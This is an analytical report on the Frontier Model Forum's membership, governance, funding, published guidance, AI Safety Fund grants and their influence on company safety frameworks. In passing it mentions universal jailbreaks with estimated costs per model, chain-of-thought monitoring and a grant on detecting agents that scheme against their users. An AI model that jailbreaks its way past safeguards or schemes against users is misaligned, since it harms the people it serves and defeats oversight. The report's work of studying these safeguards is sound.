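# The Frontier Model Forum: its record since 2023 and its influence on AI safety practice

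## What the Frontier Model Forum is and what it has published

The Frontier Model Forum (the Forum) is a non-profit organization that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023 to work on the safety and security of the most advanced AI models. Its members are companies that build such models, and their fees fund it. It publishes guidance on how to test models for dangerous capabilities and guard against them, administers an agreement under which members share warnings about threats, and manages a research fund. It has no regulatory powers, and its guidance is not binding.

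The Frontier Model Forum has set itself three mandates: to identify best practices and support the development of standards, to advance the science of AI safety and security, and to help government, academia, civil society and industry share information. It focuses mainly on large-scale harm, especially from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats and advanced cyberattacks, and none of its papers has bias, copyright or jobs in the title.

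### Founding and membership

On July 21, 2023, the White House announced voluntary commitments on AI risk from seven companies. *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), by the US privacy group EPIC, lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Among other things, they promised to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing and adopting shared standards on frontier AI safety, as worded in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks*. Five days later, four of the seven launched the Forum. They had presumably planned it alongside the pledge, since five days is very little time to set up an industry body. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, by the research center GovAI, says the launch lent weight to the commitments but notes that Amazon,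 Meta and Inflection were missing and might never join.

The joint founding statement, which Anthropic (2023) published with the other three companies, was broader than the Forum's present mandates. The Forum has since dropped the statement's fourth objective, which was to support uses of AI against problems such as climate change and cancer. The companies also promised an Advisory Board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives" and a public library of technical evaluations and benchmarks. The Forum does not mention an advisory board in its current account of its governance, and its September 2026 list of publications includes no such library.

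Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum on May 20, 2024. The Forum said at the time that both had to show that they were deploying frontier models or building toward them, and that they had a record of building safety measures into development. A group of AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul the next day (Besley, 2024, *Global AI tech companies agree to set of safety outcomes*). All six Forum members were among the 16 signatories (Benjamin, *Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI agree on AI safety commitments*), and each agreed to publish a safety framework if it had not already done so. This gave the members a reason to write such frameworks regardless of what the Forum did.

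The Frontier Model Forum appears to have six members, though Meta's membership is less certain than the others'. In June 2025 the Forum's *Membership* page listed Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and all six had board seats in its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*, published in December 2025. In August 2026 the text of its home page, *Advancing frontier AI safety and security*, named only the four founders, omitting Amazon and Meta, and a November 2026 announcement quoted nobody from Meta. These omissions don't prove that either company left. The home page still featured a technical report from April 2025, which suggests that nobody was updating it, and the Forum's list of news items includes Amazon and Meta joining but no member leaving.

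Membership in the Frontier Model Forum depends on how it defines a frontier model. In 2023 the founders defined frontier models as those that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models, which, read literally, excludes every model that already exists. For membership purposes, the Forum now means a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months, on either ordinary performance benchmarks or assessments of high-risk capabilities. A model that trails the leader therefore still counts if it beats everything that has been in wide use for at least a year. The Forum says it chose a broad definition to include more of the organizations able to contribute.

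Beyond having the means to build or deploy such models at scale, a member must:

- acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks to public safety and to society, and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing them;
- give evidence of safety reviews over a model's whole life, which must be capable of delaying or suspending its deployment;
- give evidence that it supports safety research, including evaluations by third parties and independent studies of AI's effects on society;
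- take part in the Forum's workshops and activities, and fund its safety work for at least three years.

These are real conditions, and the one about delaying deployment requires more than a statement of good intentions. But they are conditions for joining, and the published criteria include no later check on whether a member still meets them and no penalty if it does not.

### Governance and money

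Chris Meserole leads the Forum as Executive Director, and an operating board made up entirely of representatives from the member companies oversees it. The annual report lists six board members: Nicole Foster of Amazon Web Services, Michael Sellitto of Anthropic, Owen Larter of Google DeepMind, Polina Zvyagina of Meta, Natasha Crampton of Microsoft and Sasha Baker of OpenAI. Four of the six hold posts in policy or global affairs. Crampton is Microsoft's Chief Responsible AI Officer.

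The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organization, a US tax category for business leagues and trade associations rather than charities. On the day the Forum launched, Confino (2023) wrote in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members* that it might be "the first true A.I. lobby". The Forum rejects that description and says it does not lobby, though it answers government requests for comment and has testified before Congress.

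It is a small organization. Operating revenue was $2 million in fiscal year 2024 and $3 million in fiscal year 2025. If all six companies paid fees in the second of those years, they paid about half a million dollars each on average. The annual report also charts how the Forum divided its spending, and the shares sort into two sets that each add up to 100%. The order of the labels suggests which set belongs to which year, though the layout leaves some doubt:

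| | FY2024 | FY2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating revenue | $2 million | $3 million |
| Programs | 55% of spending | 61% of spending |
| Administration | 42% | 35% |
| Development | 3% | 4% |

"Development" in non-profit accounts usually means fundraising. The report doesn't give total spending, so the shares can't be converted directly into dollars. If the Forum spent all it took in, its programs cost about $1.1 million in the first year and $1.8 million in the second. For comparison, the AI Safety Fund, a research fund that the founders and philanthropic donors set up in late 2023, began with about $12 million.

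### Frontier AI frameworks

Much of the Forum's guidance concerns frontier AI frameworks, which are companies' published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test their models for and what they do when a model has them. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes the parts of such a policy. The company identifies the main risks and sets a capability threshold for each, meaning a level of dangerous capability that triggers closer scrutiny or stronger safeguards. It then assesses whether its models have reached the threshold, and adds safeguards if they have and could enable serious harm without them. The policy also sets out who is responsible for managing the risks.

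A company might set its threshold for biological weapons at a model that could give a person without specialist training the practical help needed to produce a dangerous pathogen. It can check whether a new model has reached that threshold with several kinds of test, which the Frontier Model Forum categorized in a December 2024 paper. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, give a rough first indication and allow comparison between models. In red-team exercises, experts act as attackers and try to get dangerous help from the model. Controlled studies come closest to testing the threshold itself. One group attempts a task with the model and another with only existing tools such as internet search, and the difference between their results estimates how much the model adds. Developers run many of these tests before they install safeguards, so the results reflect what the model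 can do without them. If the model is over the threshold, the framework calls for stronger safeguards, and further tests can check whether those work.

The difficult part is deciding how much help is too much, and on what evidence. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) listed standard methods of assessing capabilities, ways to validate safeguards, and the acceptable balance of risk and benefit as matters its members were still working on. Two companies that both have a framework can still set different limits.

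METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, calls these policies "frontier safety policies". Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies that have published one, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The Forum called them "frontier AI safety frameworks" until the spring of 2025, when it dropped the word "safety". By February 2026, every Forum member had published a framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk.

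### What the Forum has published

The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page listed 18 issue briefs and five technical reports in September 2026. An issue brief is a short paper that sets out definitions or emerging practice. A technical report is longer and deals with how to carry out part of a frontier AI framework. With the Forum's other formal documents, and leaving out news items, the count by year is:

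| Type | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (to September) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue briefs | 1 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 18 |
| Technical reports | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Research updates | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Comments to government | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Testimony to Congress | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In November 2026, Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reported on a later Forum proposal for rating jailbreaks, the techniques that get a model past its safeguards.

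The Forum's first two papers covered basic vocabulary. The only one from 2023 explains red teaming, and the next, from May 2024, covers how to measure training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model. Between July 2024 and August 2025, the Forum published 14 briefs and technical reports. Twelve concern evaluations, thresholds, safeguards or the frameworks that tie these together, which became the Forum's main subject. The other two are briefs on how companies secure their models and on AI as a tool for cyber defense.

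Nothing appeared in either series for almost six months. Publication resumed in January 2026 with a much wider range of topics, starting with a brief on chain-of-thought monitorability (whether people can catch misbehavior by reading a model's written reasoning) and a research update on nuclear security. The technical report on cyber risk followed in February, along with a brief on adversarial distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a rival's model without permission. This is both a commercial and a safety concern for the members. Later briefs cover incident reporting, the security of AI agents, tests in languages other than English, and the use of agents with biological tools. Agents are systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision, and no earlier brief or technical report has them in its title.

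The Forum's founding statement named six areas for research, including resistance to adversarial attacks, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and methods for overseeing systems whose work people cannot easily check. Judging by their titles, none of the briefs or technical reports in this list directly addresses any of the six, though the one on chain-of-thought monitorability comes closest.

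The guidance is also more descriptive than the phrase "best practices" suggests, and much of it began as members' existing practice. The Frontier Model Forum explains that when the technical report on capability assessments refers to what developers do, it primarily means the Forum's own members. The 2024 paper on biological tests also drew on outside experts, but its stated aim was to document current understanding and build a preliminary consensus around it. There is a good case for this approach, because a field without agreed terms needs a record of what the leading companies do, and smaller developers and governments cannot easily see it for themselves.

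### What the Forum claims to have achieved

Meserole makes three main claims in the letter at the front of the annual report. On best practices, he says the Forum "played a key role in pioneering frontier AI frameworks" and that its technical reports are the most comprehensive resource to date on implementing them. On science, he says it allocated more than $10 million through the AI Safety Fund, which paid for new tests, including one of models' skill in virology. On information sharing, he says it developed a "first-of-its-kind" agreement among its members covering vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities.

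Two of these claims need qualifying. METR traces the idea of such frameworks to its own work in 2023, and the first company policy to September of that year. The Forum's first paper on the subject, *Components of Safety Frameworks*, is dated November 2024, 14 months after the first policy and six months after the Seoul summit, where all six members had promised to publish a framework. Individual member companies were pioneers, and the Forum as a body may have helped them in private meetings, but its publications came too late to have started the practice. The two rounds of grants described in the annual report total a little over $9.2 million, and the report does not explain the gap between that figure and "more than $10m". "Allocated" may cover more than these two rounds.

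The larger problem is that papers, grants and a signed agreement show only what the Forum produced. Even a careful, useful brief can change nothing, and an agreement to share information doesn't show how much the signatories share. The Forum also chose what to list, and because it depends on its members' fees, it has little reason to include work that nobody used.

A close match between the Forum's guidance and its members' practices would be weak evidence that the guidance influenced them, since it came largely from those members. A Forum report may describe what a company was already doing. Stronger evidence would be a company framework that cites a Forum paper, a company that changed its practice after a paper came out, or an agency that adopted the Forum's wording.

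## Whether companies have adopted the Forum's guidance

The weakest evidence that a company has adopted the Forum's guidance is a citation. It shows that somebody at the company knew of the paper, but a company that funds the Forum may also cite it out of courtesy. Company text that matches the Forum's is stronger evidence, provided that the Forum's version came first and the two don't share an earlier source. The strongest evidence is a change in how a company tests, delays or protects its models after the Forum recommended that change. This is also the hardest to find, because companies seldom explain such decisions in public.

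### The components of a framework

The Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief published on November 8, 2024, offers the best chance of detecting an effect on companies' practice. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks by then, and the Forum cited all three. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs around February 2025, so any influence should show in those.

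The Forum recommended five components. In footnotes, it matched each one to the numbered commitments that its members had signed in Seoul:

| Component | What the Forum recommended | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Analyze severe risks, including CBRN weapons and cyberattacks | I |
| Thresholds | Define the levels of capability or risk that call for stronger safeguards, and give reasons | I, II |
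| Assessment | Explain how and when the company tests whether a model has reached a threshold | I, II |
| Mitigation | Describe the safeguards at each threshold, and commit to pausing if the remaining risk is too high | III, IV, V |
| Governance | Explain who ensures compliance, how the framework changes and what the company discloses | VI, VII, VIII |

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* and Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) both include all five components on the Forum's list. Amazon sets thresholds for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, describes its tests and safeguards, and has senior leaders review the results before a launch. Microsoft tracks three similar capabilities and rates each model low, medium, high or critical on them. The Forum's list came first, so both companies appear to have adopted its guidance.

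But the Seoul commitments, made six months before the brief, covered much the same content. They also required signatories to publish a framework before the Paris summit of February 2025, as the Frontier Model Forum explained in August 2024, and that is when the late frameworks appeared. Amazon presents its framework as consistent with the Seoul commitments, and Microsoft writes that its own has its "genesis" in them. Another common source was METR's August 2024 list of the elements that existing policies shared. The Forum cited that list, and Amazon thanks METR for feedback on its draft. Companies would therefore have had good reason to write the same five parts even if they had never read the Forum's brief.

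Adoption of a detail found only in the brief would be stronger evidence of the Forum's influence. One candidate is the suggestion that companies could repeat their assessments whenever a model's capabilities grow by a factor of two, four or six. Neither Amazon nor Microsoft adopted such a rule. Amazon tests during training, before deployment and before major updates, while Microsoft tests at set stages of development and then at least every six months. The suggestion resembles a policy Anthropic adopted in October 2024, a month before the brief. Under that policy, Anthropic reassessed its models after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts better training methods as well as more computation, or after six months of other improvements. If either borrowed from the other, the Forum probably borrowed from Anthropic, one of its members.

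Companies outside the Forum wrote similar policies. Six of the twelve companies whose policies METR compares are non-members: Magic, Naver, G42, Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA. They could have read the Forum's public brief, but they evidently did not need to join to arrive at the same elements. The Frontier Model Forum itself traces the first such policies to Anthropic, OpenAI and METR. Anthropic (2026) says that its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar ones within a few months, and it does not mention the Forum in that account.

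Private influence is harder to rule out. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) came out on February 7, too late for the published text to have had much effect on frameworks due that month. But the Forum had drawn on experts from its member companies, and some of them may have been drafting their own company's framework at the time. Their discussions could have shaped both the Forum's paper and the companies' frameworks, and comparing the published texts would not reveal this.

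### Companies that cite the Forum

Amazon is the clearest case of uptake. It cites the Forum's December 2024 paper on types of evaluation twice, once for the definition of an uplift study, which compares what people can do with and without a model, and once for "safeguards evaluation", a test of whether protections work once they are in place. Amazon also lists benchmarks, expert red teaming and uplift studies among its methods, all of which the Forum had categorized about seven weeks earlier. Amazon took vocabulary from the Forum, but nothing in the citations suggests that the paper determined which risks Amazon tests for or where it set its thresholds.

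Amazon also names the Forum, along with the Partnership on AI, as a place to share findings and "adopt recommendations from other leading companies". It says it will use bodies such as the Forum to share information about threats.

In 2025, Microsoft named the Forum as one source of industry security practice and as a body through which it would help develop safeguards. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) repeats both points and adds that the company contributes to the Forum's briefs and technical reports and learns from them. It cites one of these, *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), but Microsoft doesn't identify anything it changed as a result of the Forum's work. In the framework's change log, Microsoft attributes the 2026 revision to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and to new laws in New York and California. Microsoft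 added loss of control and harmful manipulation to its list of tracked capabilities after the code and laws appeared.

Two smaller changes in Microsoft's framework could have come from the Forum:

- Microsoft now identifies technical bottlenecks, the steps that an attacker would find hardest, and uses them to rule out some scenarios early. Its 2025 account of how it evaluates models did not mention bottlenecks. The Forum had recommended bottleneck assessments in the spring of 2025, but the idea is common in risk analysis and Microsoft does not credit anyone for it.
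- Microsoft used to repeat its deeper capability assessments at least every six months. It now repeats them when a deployed model's risks change materially, an adjustment it made "to align with emerging industry standards". It does not say whose standards. If it meant the Forum's, the guidance helped to remove a fixed minimum.

Anthropic is a founder of the Forum, but its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, does not name the Forum. The closest it comes is a reference to advocacy through "industry groups". The policy also departs from the components brief by setting no capability threshold for cyberattacks, which the Forum had said a framework should analyze. It has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI systems and one for automated research. Anthropic deals with some legal requirements in separate documents, so it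 may cover cyberattacks there.

This evidence covers only Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic, and does not settle whether the other three members cite the Forum in their frameworks.

### The biosafety threshold

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief of May 12, 2025, comes closer to stating a standard. The Forum describes an industry consensus on when a model's biological capabilities call for further assessment or stronger safeguards. It calls this the "non-expert uplift" threshold. An appendix gives the thresholds that all six members were using at that date. The Forum's definition compares with those of the three early adopters as follows:

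| | Who receives the help | What the model helps them do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Forum | People or groups with limited scientific expertise | Obtain, produce or deploy biological threats | Other available resources |
| Anthropic | People or groups with basic STEM backgrounds | Obtain, produce or deploy CBRN weapons | Online resources from 2023 |
| OpenAI | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
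| Google DeepMind | A low-resourced actor | Use dual-use scientific protocols, making a mass casualty event substantially easier to cause | Not stated |

The brief recorded an existing standard rather than setting a new one. The Forum derived the definition from frameworks its members had already published, and the definition's three verbs (obtain, produce, deploy) are the same ones used in Anthropic's October 2024 policy.

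The companies also agree less than the word "consensus" implies. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on an attacker's resources rather than expertise, and a trained biologist with little money would count as low-resourced but not as a non-expert. Every company requires the help to be "significant", "meaningful" or "material", but none of these words has an agreed meaning. The Forum acknowledges this and suggests that a shared definition of "significant" might be useful in future.

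The choice of baseline matters just as much. If a company compares each new model with the best tools already available, then as those tools improve, every new model seems to add little, even while the total help available to an attacker keeps growing. Comparing with a fixed year such as 2023 avoids this but becomes less realistic over time. The Forum set out both sides without choosing, and five weeks later, in its report on risk taxonomy, it still described the baseline as an open question.

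Microsoft did not move toward the brief's wording, as members might have done if it had become a standard. Its CBRN thresholds of February 2026 are essentially word for word the ones the Forum had reproduced nine months earlier. Anthropic has changed its wording, but its July 2026 threshold for people with basic technical backgrounds is still closer to its own earlier text than to the Forum's. Anthropic made a larger revision in May 2026, to its threshold for well-resourced teams. A model now reaches that threshold if it could replace one of the few hundred specialists whom such a team would otherwise need to recruit. The Forum had found full agreement only on low-skilled attackers, so here Anthropic went beyond the consensus on its own.

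The brief could still be useful as a record, even if no member changed anything. A company preparing its first framework can start from one definition instead of reconciling six. A regulator can adopt wording that the leading developers already accept, which would make it awkward for them to call the rule unworkable. Putting the six thresholds side by side also made the differences in baseline easy to see. The brief's value depends on who used it. In its annual report, the Frontier Model Forum describes the brief without naming a company that adopted or changed a threshold because of it.

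### Anthropic's change of policy

Companies' conduct is a harder test of whether they have adopted the guidance. The most prominent change since the components brief went against the brief. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of risk. In November 2024 the Forum included this kind of commitment among its components and noted that all existing frameworks contained one.

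Anthropic dropped the unilateral commitment on February 24, 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it says it cannot commit to alone. Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that can automate or greatly accelerate the work of top research teams. If it has a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses the lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that case, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. In April 2026 it clarified that it might pause in other cases too, and the July version says it "would strongly consider" doing so.

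Anthropic's main argument is that one company's pause might not make the world safer, because if others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also found that tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, and judged that one company might be unable to implement some of the strongest safeguards alone. Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

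The change is relevant to the Forum because Anthropic describes a problem of coordination among competitors, most of which are Forum members. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) counts xAI as the only major frontier lab outside the Forum, though this count leaves out Chinese developers. A joint commitment to pause would have answered at least part of Anthropic's concern. No title on the Forum's publication list suggests that it produced one, and the list shows no revision of the components brief. The Forum may have had little room to act, since rivals who agree to hold back products risk breaking competition law. Still, its guidance did not keep Anthropic, a founding member, to a commitment that the Forum had described as universal 15 months earlier.

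Other members have left their promises in place. In its February 2026 framework, Microsoft still promises to pause development and deployment if it cannot sufficiently reduce a risk. Amazon's promise has always covered only deployment.

There is also evidence that companies have strengthened their safeguards, but they don't attribute this to the Forum. Anthropic activated tighter protections against chemical and biological misuse in May 2025, the same month as the biosafety brief, but attributes them to its own policy. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* found that four companies acknowledged that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities and said they had added protections. It judged the evidence published by OpenAI, and especially by Anthropic, to be better than that of the other two.

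### Outside tests and scores

In July 2026 FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit, tested the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions. It looked for universal jailbreaks, which it defined as reusable techniques that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, and it estimated what finding one would cost an attacker. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives these results:

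| Model | Developer | Forum member? | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | Yes | None found; more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Yes | None found; more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | Yes | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | No | $58 across all domains; $24 for cyberattacks |

Google has belonged to the Forum for as long as Anthropic and OpenAI, yet its model's test results were far closer to xAI's than to theirs. FAR.AI adds that every weakness it found belonged to a known class of attack, and that other developers already defend their products against each class. Such a wide gap between founders would be surprising if sharing good practice among members had worked well here. However, Google may have known about the defenses and chosen not to use them because of cost or inconvenience. The figures also assume a low-effort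 attacker using FAR.AI's tools. The testers held some attacks back, and a model that withstood the tests could still fail against other attacks.

Forum members do better in broader assessments. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades eight companies, put Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta in the top four in July 2026. The only failing grades went to three non-members, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. But no company scored above a C+, and according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, some newer safety policies make action depend on what competitors do. The index does not grade the other two members, Amazon and Microsoft. METR's comparison covers all six members, but it describes what the policies have in common and does not rank the companies.

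Even if the members' lead in the index lasted, that would not prove the Forum caused it. The Forum admits only companies that can already show safety reviews and support for safety research, so members should score better from the day they join. They also tend to be large companies with money for safety teams. The Forum's influence might also not show up in the comparison, because its papers are public and a non-member that followed them would narrow the gap.

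Changes in the rankings over time are more informative, but they aren't evidence of the Forum's influence either. In the previous edition of the index, xAI ranked fourth and Meta sixth. By July 2026, Meta ranked above xAI. Meta had joined the Forum before both rankings, so joining cannot by itself explain its rise.

Amazon and Meta joined after the Forum had started work, so comparing their practices before and after they joined would be better still. But they joined the day before the Seoul commitments, so any later improvement could have come from either membership or the commitments.

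## Results of the AI Safety Fund and of information sharing

A grant from the AI Safety Fund pays for a particular piece of work, so its results should be easier to trace than the influence of a brief. The warnings members exchange under the Forum's agreement are much harder for outsiders to trace, because members share them in confidence.

### The Fund's money

The Forum's four founding companies set up the Fund in October 2023 with four philanthropic donors: the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Forum's members had promised at the White House to help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities in their systems. In the launch announcement, reposted in AI Singapore's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2024), the Forum called the Fund an important part of keeping that promise. The money was mainly for new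 tests of dangerous capabilities and new red-teaming techniques.

The Meridian Institute, an outside organization, ran the Fund at first. It invited particular researchers to the first round instead of holding an open competition. The round gave $4 million to 12 recipients, an average of about $333,000 each. In *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, from April 2024, the Frontier Model Forum promised that the Fund's website would list the grantees that July and carry their results.

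In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over the Fund. The second round's call for proposals had closed in January, so applicants had already been waiting five months. The Forum awarded the second-round grants in November 2025, a little over $5.2 million to 11 recipients. The takeover also made the Fund somewhat less independent. Meridian had been an intermediary between the donors and the researchers, whereas the Forum's board represents the companies whose models the grantees test. The Forum describes its review of proposals as rigorous but does not name the reviewers.

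The two rounds total $9.2 million, less than the more than $10 million that Meserole claims. The difference is most likely the Forum's share of a laboratory study that it funded with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on pandemic prevention. METR (2026) puts the cost of that study at $1.9 million, so a Forum share of about $0.8 million would close the gap. The Forum also mentions "direct funding to grantees" separately from the Fund. But Meserole's letter attributes the whole sum to the partnership with the Fund, and the Forum has not published its share of the study's cost, so that share cannot be added to the documented total. If the Fund raised $12 million, up to $2.8 million was left for administration and further grants. In August 2026 the Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page still listed only two rounds.

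### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Fund's best-known product is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the biosecurity group SecureBio completed in early 2025. It measures whether a model can help someone whose virus experiment has gone wrong. Such help could matter to an attacker because written protocols leave out much of what an experienced virologist knows. The test has 322 questions that combine text with original photographs and microscope images, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* (June 2025). Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, which cover methods with both peaceful and harmful uses but leave out explicitly hazardous material.

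OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR. It could have done so without answering most of them correctly, because the experts' scores were low. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses their average on the questions without images, 21.1%, as its human baseline.

Developers have since used the VCT. The November 2026 Beam report places its model among the highest scorers. That result covers only the 107 text questions in a 279-question version of the test and leaves out those that need images, so it is not comparable with a result from the full test. The report also uses a newer test, which covers pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use as weapons.

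*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's safety framework that also lists the VCT among its benchmarks. But in the quoted passages, the developer ties its deployment limits to other tests. One limit requires the model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions on a benchmark built with SecureBio. The developer planned to add limits based on further benchmarks. It had adopted the VCT, but under those terms a poor VCT result would not have stopped a release.

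The VCT was most useful while models did worse than experts, because a low score gave a company some reason to think its model could not help much with difficult laboratory work. Once models outscored the experts, as o3 did at about the time the test appeared, the results no longer gave that reassurance. A high score does not establish that a model is dangerous, however, because a person using it still has to ask the right questions, recognize bad advice and carry out the work by hand.

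### The laboratory trial

The study with Sentinel Bio, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), tested those remaining steps. It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One could use the internet, while the other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received no protocols and had to work out which materials to use.

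The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless stand-in virus. The AI group did no better:

| Result | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Only nine people finished, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a disadvantage) to 2.62. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often supplied wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. Both groups rated YouTube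 as their most helpful resource.

The benefit was much larger for tasks done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. People's difficulty in getting good answers from the models may therefore explain part of the gap between benchmark and laboratory results, and better products or more practice could reduce that difficulty. METR notes that 40% of the AI group in the laboratory trial never uploaded an image, although photographs could have helped the models diagnose problems.

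The trial is the Forum's most informative scientific result. A METR researcher helped run it, and METR reports that the outcome surprised most specialists and led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* adds that forecasts of biological risk moved closer together once respondents had seen the result and each other's predictions. Work that the Forum helped pay for therefore changed expert opinion. But the trial tested models from mid-2025, and METR recommends repeating such trials about every six months.

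### How many grants have a visible result

The Fund's other identifiable product is the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark, from the research company Nemesys Insights. It contains about 1,000 prompts, organized by the stages of a bacterial attack so that developers can see where a model would help an attacker most. In June 2025 the Forum was withholding the prompts and related papers until a review determined whether they were too dangerous to publish, and they were still pending that December. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites a first paper on the framework, published by Ackerman and colleagues in 2025. The prompts do not appear to be public. Keeping them private is reasonable for such material, but it prevents outsiders from judging their quality.

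The VCT and the bacterial benchmark are the two visible results from 23 grants. Both came from the first round, and the Forum's annual report names none of that round's other ten projects. A search for research papers that acknowledge the Fund found none, though it did not check every grantee individually. Some results may exist that don't clearly credit the Fund, but the disclosures still fall short of the promise to publish both the grantees and their findings.

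It is too early to judge the second round in the same way. Granted AI, a grants database, lists a limit of $500,000 and one year for projects under one of its calls, so work that began in November 2025 would only just have finished. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names all 11 recipients, grouped here by the apparent subject of their projects:

| Subject | Recipients and projects |
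|---|---|
| Biology | California Institute of Technology (detecting proteins that mimic threats); Faculty AI (automated red teaming); FutureHouse (benchmarks for AI-designed experiments); SecureBio (agents' ability to carry out harmful tasks) |
| Cybersecurity | Morgan State University (people's performance with and without AI); Nemesys Insights (a benchmark and human uplift study); University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign (agents that operate computers) |
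| Oversight of agents | Apollo Research (detecting agents that scheme against their users); Institute for Decentralized AI (networks of agents); University of Toronto (sanctions among agents) |
| Safeguards | FAR.AI (the gap between models' safety and attackers' abilities) |

Two publications from 2026 resemble projects on this list, though the similarity doesn't prove that the Fund paid for either. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on biological tasks that correspond to steps toward serious harm, much like SecureBio's project. FAR.AI's July leaderboard of models' safeguards covers a subject close to that of its grant. If the Fund did pay for the leaderboard, money from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI helped finance a comparison of their own models, which readers of the results would want to know.

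### Whether others would have paid

Someone else would probably have funded the VCT. METR estimates that it cost about $0.4 million, a small sum for a large AI company or a foundation, and developers already hire the same specialists directly. Amazon, for instance, used Nemesys to assess its Nova Premier model. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) reports that Nemesys gave the model 120 biology prompts and had three experts score each response. The model answered 78 directly, including 44 that experts had said it should definitely refuse.

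However, a test that one company commissions can stay inside that company. SecureBio's test is available to regulators, academics and other developers' safety teams, and this wider access may be the Fund's main contribution. The Forum's effect on the laboratory trial is harder to judge. The trial already had a second funder, and METR considers the need for skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, since the trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work. Without the Forum, it might have been smaller or later, and even a few months' delay matters when the models change so quickly.

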